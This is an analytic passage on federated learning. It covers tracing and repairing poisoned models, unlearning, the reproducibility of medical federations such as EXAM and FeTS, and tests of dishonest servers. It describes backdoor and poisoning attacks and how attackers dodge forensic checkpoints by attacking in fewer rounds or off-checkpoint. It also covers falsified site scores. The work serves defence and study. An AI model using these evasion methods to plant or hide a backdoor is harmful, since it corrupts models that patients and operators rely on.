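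Khan and colleagues found that the defence papers they surveyed relied on image classification, so there is least evidence for the language models that people increasingly want to train with federated learning. There is also little evidence from working systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their simulations on public datasets because the data in real federated systems are proprietary, and the other experiments in this section are also simulations. Simulations can show what a given number of attackers could do to a given model, but not how many attackers a bank or a keyboard maker faces.

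## Can a poisoned model be traced to its source and repaired?

Suppose the defences failed, and the five hospitals are now using a classifier that labels a child's scan "clear" although it shows an obvious tumour. An investigator cannot search the training data for the cause, but if the server kept the clients' updates, she can look for the ones that moved the model towards the wrong label.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, a method for identifying the clients that poisoned a model. It covers backdoors and other attacks on chosen inputs, and it needs one misclassified input to start from.

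### Scoring each client's influence

During training, the server saves the shared model and the participating clients' updates at checkpoints, by default every tenth round. Suppose someone later reports that the model gives input $x$ the wrong label $y$. Let $\ell(x,y;w)$ be the model's loss when $y$ counts as the right answer. This loss falls as the model becomes more likely to make the mistake, so the server scores each client by how much its updates lowered it:

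$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top} g_i^t$$

Here $g_i^t$ is client $i$'s update at checkpoint $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size. The sum covers the checkpoints in which the client took part.

An honest client can also get a high score. For example, a screening centre where almost every scan is clear will push the model towards "clear" for any picture, even if all its labels are correct. The server therefore computes a control score $s'_i$ in the same way, but replaces $x$ with a picture of random noise. The screening centre should score high on both pictures, while a client that planted a backdoor should score high only on $x$.

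The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average $s$ is positive. It computes the ratio of $s'$ to $s$ for each of these groups. It flags a group as a source of the poisoning if its ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

Take a model with two parameters. Raising the first makes "clear" more likely for every picture, and raising the second makes it more likely only for pictures with a certain mark in the corner, which the child's scan has. If the gradient is $(-1,-1)$ for the scan and $(-1,0)$ for the noise, three hospitals might score as follows at one checkpoint:

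| Hospital | Update | $s$ | $s'$ | $s'/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital E | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening centre | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General hospital | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | −0.6 | not used |

The combined ratio for Hospital E and the screening centre is 0.5, so the server accuses Hospital E.

Because this threshold is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, at least one group is always at or below it. FLForensics therefore produces an accusation whenever any group has a positive average score, even if the misclassification was an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues suggest a check that treats the error as ordinary if the two scores are similar in every remaining group. It correctly classified 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. But at those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 reported errors came from an attack, about 10 attacked inputs and 20 ordinary errors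 would lead to an accusation.

The published settings also require at least seven clients in a group, so five hospitals would have to compare their scores directly. The experiments do not show how reliable that comparison would be.

### What the theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that a malicious client has an $s$ at least as high as that of an honest client with few examples of label $y$, and an $s'-s$ no larger than any honest client's. They assume that every client takes part in every checkpoint round, that the loss changes linearly near the current model, and that the control picture is a real example of $y$ rather than noise.

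The theorem also assumes that, at every checkpoint, a malicious client's update would leave the loss on $x$ no higher than an honest client's update would, and the loss on the control picture no lower. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because with a linear loss the scores are sums of those differences. The theorem orders the scores but does not guarantee a gap between honest and malicious clients, so evidence that grouping works has to come from experiments.

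### How often it accuses the wrong client

The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except the one on fruit photographs, which used 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. Each cell gives the number of honest clients accused, then the number of malicious clients missed.

| Dataset | Backdoor with a trigger | Trigger and a disguised update | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
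| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

The control score made a large difference. Without it, FLForensics flagged ten honest clients in the CIFAR-10 trigger test. FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent updates during training, did far worse against disguised updates. On CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, it flagged all 80 honest clients and none of the malicious ones. However, FLForensics has an easier task because it starts with an example of the attack.

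Jia and colleagues picked one misclassified input at random for each dataset, so the zeros do not show how much the result depends on the input. FLForensics also did less well when clients' data differed more, missing three of the 20 malicious clients in the most uneven split tested. The method does not work for untargeted attacks, because they have no chosen inputs to distinguish from the control picture.

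Attackers can try to avoid being traced by attacking in fewer rounds. When malicious clients attacked in a random half of the rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 54.5% of the time, and FLForensics missed two of them and accused one honest client. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, the backdoor worked 20% of the time and FLForensics missed seven. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers can't both do damage and avoid detection. The results mostly support this, although a hospital would still consider a 20% success rate harmful. When a trigger had no effect, FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and accused ten honest clients.

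It also caught every client that attacked at fixed intervals of two or five rounds. But both intervals divide evenly into ten, so these attacks fell on either every checkpoint or none, and the perfect detection suggests every one. A client that behaved honestly at each checkpoint would leave no evidence of its attacks in the record. The server could make this harder by choosing checkpoints at random and keeping them secret.

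### Tracing an attack during training

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for attacks during training. It examines several features of each update separately, such as the signs of its values and the changes to the classification layer. It also uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a changing quantity from its past, to detect abrupt changes in a client's behaviour. For each client it flags, FLTracer reports when the attack happened, its apparent aim and type, and which part of the update it affected.

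With non-IID data, FLTracer detected over 96.88% of attackers on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.67% of honest clients. This assumes that honest clients' data stay the same or change slowly. If Hospital E bought a new scanner, its updates could change abruptly for an innocent reason, and Zhang and colleagues accept losing such clients to keep poisoned updates out. If the hospital's labels had been wrong from the first round, there would be no abrupt change to detect, and FLTracer would have to detect the problem from other features.

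With FLTracer, the hospitals could identify an update that looked like a backdoor, but they could not determine whether it caused the model's error on the child's scan. FLForensics starts from the scan, so it is better suited to investigating a particular error.

### Keeping the updates

Both tools need each client's individual update. If every number takes four bytes, saving the shared model and $n$ updates of $d$ parameters for $R$ rounds takes

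$$4d(n+1)R \text{ bytes}$$

The table applies this to three examples. The model sizes are assumptions, and the keyboard example uses the numbers of phones and rounds from the Japanese model described earlier.

| Example | Parameters | Clients per round | Rounds | Every round saved | Every tenth round saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hospitals, image classifier | 25 million | 5 | 1,000 | 600 GB | 60 GB |
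| Five companies, language model | 7 billion | 5 | 1,000 | 168 TB | 16.8 TB |
| Phone keyboard | 10 million | 6,500 | 3,000 | 780 TB | 78 TB |

The hospitals could keep everything on one ordinary disk. An operator training on phones could save space by keeping only every tenth round, but most phones would then be missing from the record, because a phone that takes part in two randomly chosen rounds has an 81% chance of appearing in none of the saved rounds. FLForensics still worked in a test where only a tenth of the clients took part in each round, but the server in that test had saved every round.

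Privacy is a harder problem for the hospitals than storage. Under secure aggregation, the server could calculate the hospitals' combined influence on the child's scan, but not Hospital E's share. Turning secure aggregation off would expose each hospital's update and some of its data.

Jia and colleagues point out that an intruder with access to the server from the start could copy the updates whether or not the server saves them. They acknowledge that an archive of the updates creates a new risk if someone breaks in after training. The hospitals would have to protect the archive for as long as they might want to investigate an error.

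The commitments used in RoFL might offer a compromise. An influence score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an update, so a client could in principle use its commitment to prove its score without revealing the update. The score would still disclose something about the client's data, and the client would have to be available to produce the proof.

### Watermarks that disappear

With a watermark, clients could check whether a model was trained on their data without needing an archive of updates. The method applies to text that a language model has written. A secret key determines which words the model uses slightly more often, and a second model trained on enough of this text shows the same bias. Anyone with the key can test for it.

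Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, tested whether watermarks in clients' training text could be detected in the federated model. Two of the 30 clients trained on watermarked text. With plain averaging, one of the two kinds of watermark they tested was clearly detectable in the larger models. In the strongest case, the probability of such a signal arising by chance was about $10^{-24}$. When the server used a robust aggregation rule instead, the watermark was no longer detectable, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.61 in the four main comparisons. Even with nine watermarking clients, robust aggregation raised the probability from about $10^{-14}$ to 0.73.

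The rule removed the watermark signal because updates from watermarked text were outliers. Huang and colleagues describe a server that does this deliberately to hide whose data it used, but a server using the rule only to stop poisoning could erase the watermark by accident. The erasure would not be noticeable from the model's quality, because the rule raised the final loss by at most 0.34%.

The clean clients had IID data, and the experiments covered one family of models and one robust aggregation rule, which was given the share of watermarking clients. Part of the difference between updates came from comparing machine-written text with human text, but a strong watermark still disappeared when every client used machine-written text. Even a detectable watermark would show only that a client's data had influenced the model, not that the data had caused a particular error.

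### Removing a client from the finished model

Once the hospitals decide that Hospital E is responsible, the most reliable way to remove its influence is to train again from the beginning without it. In the CIFAR-10 test with rare inputs, Jia and colleagues did this after missing two attackers. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. The hospitals could instead go back to a saved model from before the attack, but they may not know when it started, and if the labels were always wrong, every saved model after the first round is affected.

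Retraining requires every remaining client to repeat all its work. The server cannot avoid this by replaying the stored updates without Hospital E's, because the other hospitals computed their updates on a model that Hospital E had already influenced. In the earlier one-parameter model, a client with 75% positive labels has the gradient $w-0.75$. If the poisoned model was at 0.4 in some round and the repaired model is at 0.6 in the same round, the stored update is −0.35 but the correct gradient is −0.15.

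Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, correct the stored updates with a method called FedEraser. The remaining clients train briefly on the repaired model to produce a new update $\hat U$, and the server combines its direction with the length of the old update $U$:

$$\tilde U = \lVert U\rVert\,\frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U\rVert}$$

FedEraser's server stores updates from only every second round, and the clients do half the usual local training, so the expected speed-up is fourfold. In tests with 20 clients, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times faster than retraining, and its accuracy was within 0.61 percentage points of retraining's on average. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when the stored updates were replayed without correction. These tests removed an ordinary client rather than a poisoner, so they do not show whether a backdoor would survive. The lengths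 of the old updates may also still reflect some of the removed client's influence.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, did test recovery from poisoning. Their server estimates most of the new updates itself:

$$\hat g_i^t = \bar g_i^t + \tilde H_i^t(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $\bar g_i^t$ is the stored update, $\hat w_t$ and $\bar w_t$ are the repaired and original models, and $\tilde H_i^t$ estimates how fast the client's gradient changes. In the one-parameter model this rate is exactly 1, so the estimate is $-0.35 + (0.6-0.4) = -0.15$, the correct gradient. In a neural network the estimates contain errors, so the server still asks clients for real updates at the start, at the end, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is unusually large.

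In one test on MNIST, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. The theory is less general than this suggests. It assumes plain averaging, a strongly convex loss, and a server that has identified every malicious client. If each estimate is wrong by at most $M$, the repaired model then ends up no further from the retrained one than

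$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}} \approx \frac{2M}{\mu}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, which the approximation takes to be small, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves. Neural networks do not have a strongly convex loss, so the practical case for FedRecover depends on the experiments.

FedRecover also stayed close to retraining when the server had wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients. But the model retrained for comparison had lost the same clients, so the result does not show that their patients were unaffected.

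Both repair methods need an archive of individual client updates, which secure aggregation prevents the server from keeping. Cao and colleagues estimate that storing the updates for a small image classifier would take about 100 TB if a million clients each took part in 100 rounds. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes a variant for recommendation systems that saves space by storing only the important updates. Another approach, from the 2022 paper *Federated Unlearning*, starts with the departing client reversing its own training. A hospital that had discovered a faulty import script could do this, but the other hospitals could not rely on a saboteur to cooperate.

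If Hospital E has most of the children's scans, removing it may replace one error on children's scans with another. If the hospital made an honest mistake, it would be better for it to correct its labels and for all the participants to retrain the model with the corrected data.

### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo, a language-model design that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, makes withdrawal much simpler. Each data owner trains a module on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of a shared public model. The developers then combine the modules, and a router selects which to use for each piece of text. If an owner withdraws, the operator removes that owner's module, and the rest of the model keeps working without retraining.

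This works because the owners do not train in shared rounds. No other module has learned from a model that the departing owner influenced, so there are no old updates to correct. Errors would also be easier to investigate, because the operator could switch off one module at a time and see whether the error disappeared, without keeping an archive of updates.

The model would still lose any useful knowledge in the module, and a poisoned module could do harm until somebody noticed. Five hospitals with an ordinary image classifier would have to build a different kind of model to adopt the design.

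### Cause, corruption and intent

An accusation against Hospital E could mean that its update caused the error, that its data were corrupted, or that somebody there corrupted them on purpose, and each claim needs different evidence.

In FLForensics, a high influence score means the hospital's updates moved the model towards the wrong answer. This is some evidence of cause, but the score is approximate and uses only the saved rounds. Retraining without Hospital E is a more direct test, but it would not show whether the hospital's labels were wrong or its patients were unusual.

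None of these methods can establish that the data were corrupted, because different datasets can produce the same update and a client can falsify an update while its data are clean. To find out, someone has to compare Hospital E's labels with the scans or the patients' notes. If the labels are wrong, the hospitals could train once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. An error that appeared only with the original labels would be good evidence that those labels caused it.

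The methods provide little evidence of intent, although the papers call the clients they flag "malicious". FLForensics formally defines a malicious client by what it is trying to do, but the proof uses only the effect of the client's updates on the loss, and a broken import script can have the same effect.

Even a backdoor with a visible trigger could be an accident. Suppose one of Hospital E's scanners prints a small mark in the corner of every picture, and the import script swaps the labels only for that scanner. The model could learn to label any picture with the mark "clear", and FLForensics could correctly trace the error to Hospital E. To find out whether this was deliberate, the investigator would need to check the script's change history and the access logs, and talk to the people who worked on the script.

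## Can anyone else reproduce a federated result?

Retraining the classifier without Hospital E would help to show whether the hospital caused an error, but only if the consortium can run the training again. An outsider who doubts the classifier's published accuracy has even less to work with. Such a reader might try three things:

- Rerun the training with the same data, code and settings, and see whether the same model comes out.
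- Repeat the study with other hospitals and patients, and see whether the conclusion still holds.
- Check the evaluation, by testing the finished model or by recalculating its reported scores from more detailed results.

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. If Hospital E's import script swapped its labels, a perfect rerun would swap them again and produce the same faulty model. Hospitals without that script might train a better model, but the improvement could also come from differences in their patients. An independent test of the finished model might reveal its errors without showing where they came from.

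### Why a rerun gives a different model

Outsiders cannot rerun the training because they cannot get the data. Even the hospitals may be unable to, because one may have left the consortium or deleted records after a patient withdrew consent. Training done on phones cannot be rerun at all. About 8.5 million phones contributed to the Japanese keyboard model described earlier, and many of their owners will have since deleted messages or bought new phones.

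The clients would also have to take part in the same rounds as before. If one hospital lost its connection in round 30, that round's average left out the hospital's update, and all later updates started from a slightly different model.

Much of the data preparation happens inside each hospital, where nobody else can see it. The hospital crops and rescales its images and decides how to handle missing values. If it later replaces the software it used for this and keeps no copy, it cannot recreate its training data from the original records. In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from five federated projects and warn that two sites can use the same schema but interpret it differently.

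Training also relies on random numbers, for example to choose the order of the examples. The clients can repeat these choices if they record the seeds that generated them. But a consortium that wants to keep its differential privacy guarantee can't publish the seed for the privacy noise, because anyone who had it could subtract the noise and undo the protection.

Even without noise, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that adds updates as they arrive may get a slightly different average each time, and many rounds of training can magnify the difference. Secure aggregation avoids this at the server because it adds whole numbers, but clients still round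 during their own training.

The realistic goal is a similar model rather than an identical one, which makes small effects hard to confirm. If the accuracy of honest reruns of the hospitals' training has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between one run with Hospital E and one without it has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from chance alone. To detect a real effect of 0.4 points at two standard errors, the hospitals would need about 13 runs of each kind, which would give a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/13}\approx 0.2$ points.

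### Most published federations are simulations

Many studies avoid most of these obstacles because one research team simulated all the clients. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment that increased the number of participating institutions from 50 to 100, using BraTS 2018, a public collection of brain scans. The paper also mentions that the scans came from 13 institutions, so most of the 100 must have been subsets of the same public data. Anyone can download the scans and try to repeat the work, but such an experiment shows little about what happens when real hospitals lose connections, leave, or prepare their data differently.

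Two reviews have counted how many medical studies applied federated learning in real life. Ting and co-authors (2024) examined 612 studies published up to August 2023 and found that 5.2%, or about 32, had done so. *Federated learning in healthcare*, by Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), covers 772 studies listed in the medical database PubMed since 2016, of which 25, or 3.2%, were real deployments. The later review found fewer deployments in total, so the two must have searched different literature or defined a deployment differently, and the lower percentage is not evidence of a decline.

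Pitsik and colleagues also report that real deployments generally performed about as well as centralised training. Researchers can make that comparison only when they are able to pool the data.

A study can be easy to rerun and still be poor. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* reviewed 89 papers that proposed new methods and found systemic problems that compromised many of them. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* found that only 5 of 13 studies used public data, and judged 6 of the 13 to be at high risk of bias.

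Readers cannot always tell from an abstract whether a federated study used real hospitals or simulated them. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a six-level scale, modelled on the one used for self-driving cars, that separates simulations from working federations. Authors would have to state their study's level in one sentence of the abstract.

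### EXAM

The EXAM model predicts how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at an emergency department. Twenty institutions on four continents trained it in 2020 on 16,148 cases, each with a chest X-ray and measurements from the patient's record.

EXAM's developers published the trained models, the code for training and testing, and guidelines for preparing the data, but the patients' data stayed at the institutions. An outsider can therefore test EXAM on other patients, or use its code to train a new model at other hospitals, but cannot rerun the original training.

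Even the institutions would find it difficult to repeat the study exactly. They carried out 140 federated runs in about three months. Each run had up to 20 clients, depending on which were connected and had suitable data. Each site filled in missing measurements using a method fitted to its own patients, and nobody carefully harmonised the data between sites. The published description also gives the number of measurements from the patient record as 19 in one place and 21 in another, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to consult the code.

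Repeating the study with new patients could give a different result because medical practice had changed, even if neither study contained a mistake. EXAM learned from the oxygen that patients received, which was not always the oxygen they needed. Early in the pandemic, many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen severe case above a randomly chosen milder one. On the sites' own test patients, the average AUC was 0.795 for models trained at a single site and 0.920 for the federated model. Outsiders cannot check these scores, because the test patients' data are not available either.

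The developers also tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training, and report an average AUC of 0.944 for 24-hour predictions and 0.924 for 72-hour predictions. At the largest of the three, EXAM identified 95.0% of the patients who died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88.2% of the others. One of the smaller hospitals had no such cases within 24 hours, so the test there could not measure how well EXAM detects them.

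The results from the three hospitals are stronger evidence than the scores from the training sites, and researchers can apply for access to the data behind them. But these hospitals were in the same state as several of the training hospitals and shared an ethics board with them. Their patients differed from those in the training data, though probably less than patients in a country that contributed no training data would.

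### The FeTS brain-tumour federation

Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on MRI scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* that FeTS used 6,314 cases from 71 sites on six continents. Its software builds on OpenFL, an open-source library for federated training.

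Pati and colleagues released the final models, the complete source code, and tables of results with the scripts that plot them. Scans from only 231 cases, collected at 16 sites, are public. The team trained its starting model on these, so an outsider can repeat that first stage, but it used less than 4% of the cases.

The tables in the released files are useful for checking the evaluation. A reader should be able to use them to investigate two discrepancies in the paper. The abstract reports a 23% improvement in outlining the whole tumour, but the results section reports 16%. The text describes a central test set of 332 cases, but the caption of the plot that uses it gives 154. However, most of the scores in the files come from the sites, and recalculating an average doesn't show that the scores are true.

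Repeating the study elsewhere would take a great deal of expert work. At each site, software drew a first outline of the tumour and specialists corrected it by hand. Pati and colleagues cite earlier research in which outlines of the same tumour varied by 28% between experts, and by 20% when one expert drew it twice. New specialists would therefore produce somewhat different labels, and the same model would get a different score. The engineering is also demanding. *Federated learning’s uncomfortable truth*, an account of building another health federation, reports that every site needed people who could run, debug and validate the training, and that firewall settings alone took weeks.

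#### Testing outside the training sites

FeTS kept six sites, with 590 cases, out of training. Pati and colleagues measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. The final model's score was 15% higher than the starting model's for the part of the tumour that absorbs contrast dye, 27% higher for the tumour core and 16% higher for the whole tumour.

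The team chose the six sites because those sites expected to join late, so they are not a random sample. Some of these sites' scans were copied to one place, where the team could run the tests itself instead of relying on scores from the sites. The team also used this central set to compare ten candidate versions of the model. Choosing a version by its score on a test set slightly inflates that score, although the candidates differed little.

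One training site, Site 48, had drawn incorrect outlines for its 46 cases. Pati and colleagues noticed this only after training ended, when they looked into the site's unusually low validation scores. The shared model kept improving and they saw no sign of harm, but they do not know how much better it would have been without the errors.

#### The FeTS challenge

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a competition run by the same initiative. One task compares rules for combining updates, all under the same conditions. The other tests how well tumour-outlining algorithms work on scans from many clinical sites. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that the best of six teams in the 2024 edition had mean Dice scores between 0.73 and 0.76 for the three tumour regions.

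A competition like this makes methods comparable because every team faces the same test and an outside party scores the results. It does not reproduce the original federation, whose private scans remain at the hospitals.

### Five efforts, unevenly reproducible

The appendix to Kotevska and colleagues' September 2026 paper is unusually clear about what a reviewer can rerun. The table also includes the two efforts for which the appendix lists nothing.

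| Work | What a reviewer can rerun | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training across three US nuclear-security laboratories | Speed measurements on public research papers, in about four hours on equivalent chips | Training on classified systems |
| Fine-tuning a chemistry model on four US supercomputers | A smaller version, using public data | The full run, without computing time at all four facilities |
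| FedQueue, a method for handling delays in supercomputer queues | A simulation on one machine, in about an hour | The same queues and delays in live use |
| TraMark, a watermark for tracing leaked models | A simulation with ten clients and small photographs, in 45 minutes | Performance in a deployed federation |
| NeuroFL, a Canadian brain-research platform, and several commercial deployments | Nothing listed | The deployments themselves |

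In general, the closer the work is to real use on private data, the less of it an outsider can repeat. For the nuclear-security laboratories, the reproducible result is how quickly the computers process text. An outsider could not use that speed to tell whether one laboratory's data had damaged the model that the three laboratories later trained on proprietary data.

A federated result can be hard to reproduce even when the data are public, as they are in the chemistry project. Its error on test questions fell steadily over eight rounds, from 1.39 to 0.37, but few readers could verify this because the full experiment used more than 1,700 graphics processors at once.

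### Why self-reported scores are weak evidence

When nobody can pool the test data, each client usually tests the model on its own patients and reports a score. The server then calculates an average weighted by the number of patients. Take three hospitals with 1,000 test patients each and an accuracy of 92%, and a fourth with 100 patients and an accuracy of 55%:

$$\frac{3\times 1{,}000\times 0.92 + 100\times 0.55}{3{,}100} = \frac{2{,}815}{3{,}100} \approx 90.8\%$$

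If half the small hospital's patients have tumours, the model is close to useless there, yet the average is only 1.2 points below 92%. If the model got every patient there wrong, the average would still be 89.0%. Giving each hospital equal weight would produce 82.8%, which makes the problem more visible but doesn't show which hospital has it.

Averages can hide benefits in the same way. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated models with local ones at 21 Brazilian hospitals. For a small neural network, federated training raised the AUC by 0.06 on average. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, so a large hospital deciding whether to join would learn little from the average.

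Reporting each site's score separately solves this problem only if the scores are right. An honest hospital can report misleading scores because its test labels usually come from the same source as its training labels. If Hospital E's script swaps the labels on children's scans and the model learns the wrong answers, those answers will match the labels in Hospital E's test set, and the hospital will report high accuracy for children. The other four hospitals have too few children's scans to reveal the error, and a corrected model would appear to perform worse at Hospital E.

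A malicious client can make up its score. In the example above, the small hospital could report 92% and hide the failure. Because the server cannot count the patients, the hospital could also claim 10,000 test patients and 100% accuracy, which would raise the average to 98.2%.

False scores can also influence which model the consortium keeps. During EXAM's training, the server picked the best version by averaging the validation scores that the sites sent after each round. Under a procedure like this, a client that had planted a backdoor could give its highest scores to the versions where its backdoor worked best.

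### What a consortium can publish instead

A consortium that cannot release patient data can still publish other evidence.

| What it publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Code, including each site's data preparation | Whether the method works as described, and how it does on other data | Whether every client ran that code |
| Configuration, such as settings and software versions | Whether a different result comes from a different set-up | How much of the difference is chance, without repeated runs |
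| Participation log | Which clients contributed in each round, and with what weight | Whether the stated numbers of patients are correct |
| Model checkpoints | When an error first appeared | Which client caused it |
| Results for each site and patient group | Whether an average hides a failure | Whether the sites reported truthfully |
| An external test set, or access to someone who holds one | How accurate the finished model is on those patients | How it handles patients or backdoor triggers that the set lacks |

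Model checkpoints, an external test set and a participation log are more informative together. With the checkpoints and an external set of children's scans, a reader could test the model from every tenth round. If accuracy on children began to fall after round 400, the reader could check the participation log to see who had joined or returned around then. This would narrow the search but not prove who was responsible. The reader would also have to trust the log, unless a cryptographic record tied it to the actual training.

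Publishing more of the training record can expose patient data. Pati and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to extract training data from both intermediate and final models. If only one hospital took part in a round, the checkpoints before and after that round would reveal the hospital's update. A score for a group of three patients might disclose one patient's diagnosis to someone who knew the other two diagnoses. Kotevska and colleagues recommend checking for these risks before releasing a model, its metrics or its outputs. A consortium might therefore publish only some checkpoints and combine very small patient groups, but give an independent reviewer the full record.

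The external test set is the best protection against false scores if no client controls it. Ideally, someone outside the consortium would choose the patients before training began, have specialists label the scans independently, and run the finished model without showing the developers the labels. The set also needs enough patients from the groups most likely to be harmed. With 100 children's scans and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the test would detect a drop to 55% but could easily miss a drop to 87%.

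## Can cryptography or sealed hardware replace inspection?

A participation log is only as reliable as the server that wrote it. A dishonest server could ignore Hospital E's update, give another hospital double weight, or send out a model unrelated to the updates it received. The hospitals see only the model that comes back, but several methods let them check more than that without looking at anyone's data. Most of these methods target a dishonest server or contractor, so their usefulness against a hospital whose labels are wrong has to be assessed separately.

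### Tests that a client can run on the server

*Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies a server that computes two averages in each round. It sends the proper average to most clients, but sends its target an average of the target's updates alone. The target therefore keeps training on its own data, and its model starts to memorise that data. The server can then tell more easily whether a particular record was in the target's training data. The score for one such attack rose from 0.51 to 0.70 on handwritten digits and from 0.75 to 0.97 on pictures of tissue samples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

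The paper proposes three tests. In each, the client adds a small mark to its own contribution and measures how much of the mark remains after averaging.

- **Flipped labels.** The client flips some labels in its rarest class and compares its accuracy on the flipped examples before and after averaging. Other clients' data should correct the flips, so a small drop is suspicious.
- **A trigger.** The client trains a backdoor into its own update and counts how often the returned model responds to the trigger.
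- **A fingerprint.** The client adds a secret vector $s$ to its update and computes $\langle G, s\rangle$, where $G$ is the update that comes back. Among five equally weighted hospitals, a fingerprint of strength 1 should return at about 0.2. If the server averaged only that hospital's update, it returns at 1.

With five clients and one target, the fingerprint test detected the server's cheating in the first round on all five datasets. Its F1 score was 1.0 on four of them and 0.8 on the fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 0.7 as the maximum for all three tests. The flipped-label test was less reliable. On CIFAR-10 it detected every case of cheating, but nearly half of its accusations were false, which is hardly better than always accusing the server.

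When the server targeted three of seven clients together, the other two targets diluted each fingerprint. The test took eight rounds to work on the digits dataset and failed on the other four datasets. Flipped labels still gave a signal in the first round on four of the five datasets.

A hospital that runs the first two tests poisons the model on a small scale. El Mestari and colleagues found that one testing client did no noticeable harm, but ten of 20 lowered accuracy by about two points when they flipped the labels on 35% of their rarest class. They acknowledge that an honest server using Krum or a trimmed mean might exclude the tester as an attacker. The tester might not notice, because all three tests are designed to detect too much influence. If the server drops Hospital E's update, the mark disappears and the hospital concludes that the averaging was honest.

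An honest server may also be mistaken for a dishonest one if Hospital E has most of the children's scans, because the other hospitals then have little data to correct flipped labels on those scans.

These tests assume that clients cannot communicate with each other. Five hospitals can, so they could use the simpler method of comparing hashes of the models they received. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so a mismatch would reveal that the server had sent out different versions. The average could still be wrong even if all the hashes matched.

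### Proving that the server followed its rule

Lesaignoux and colleagues have the server prove that it did the averaging correctly. Each client scales its update to length 1, which gives $u_i$, and publishes a commitment to every parameter and to the original length. The commitments go on a board where nobody can change or delete an entry. The client also sends the server the values themselves. The server then does three things:

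1. It adds up the scaled updates to get $\bar u$ and computes the cosine between $\bar u$ and each $u_i$.
2. It keeps the updates whose cosine is at least a public threshold $T$.
3. It restores the kept updates to their original lengths and averages them.

It publishes a zero-knowledge proof for each step. Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the protocol tests the cosine in a form that needs only multiplication and comparison:

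$$\langle \bar u, u_i\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar u, u_i\rangle^2 \ge T^2\,\lVert \bar u\rVert^2$$

Anyone who can read the board can verify the proofs. The verifier also checks that the proofs cover every signed submission for that round, so the server cannot leave out a hospital before scoring without being detected.

Suppose three hospitals' scaled updates are $(1,0)$, a fourth's is $(0.8,0.6)$ and Hospital E's is $(-1,0)$. The sum is $(2.8,0.6)$, and the cosines are 0.98 for the first three, 0.91 for the fourth and −0.98 for Hospital E. With a threshold of 0.903, the value in the paper's timing tests, the server keeps four updates and excludes E's. Now suppose Hospital E is an honest specialist and sends $(0.6,0.8)$. Its cosine is 0.81, so the server excludes it as well. The proofs are valid in both cases because the server followed its rule.

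The protocol hides from the clients which updates the server rejected, and how many. This gives attackers less feedback for crafting updates that barely pass the threshold. But a specialist client, such as a children's hospital, could contribute to every round without learning that the server had rejected all its updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention publishing the exclusions as an option, which would simplify the proofs but reveal which clients the server had rejected and when.

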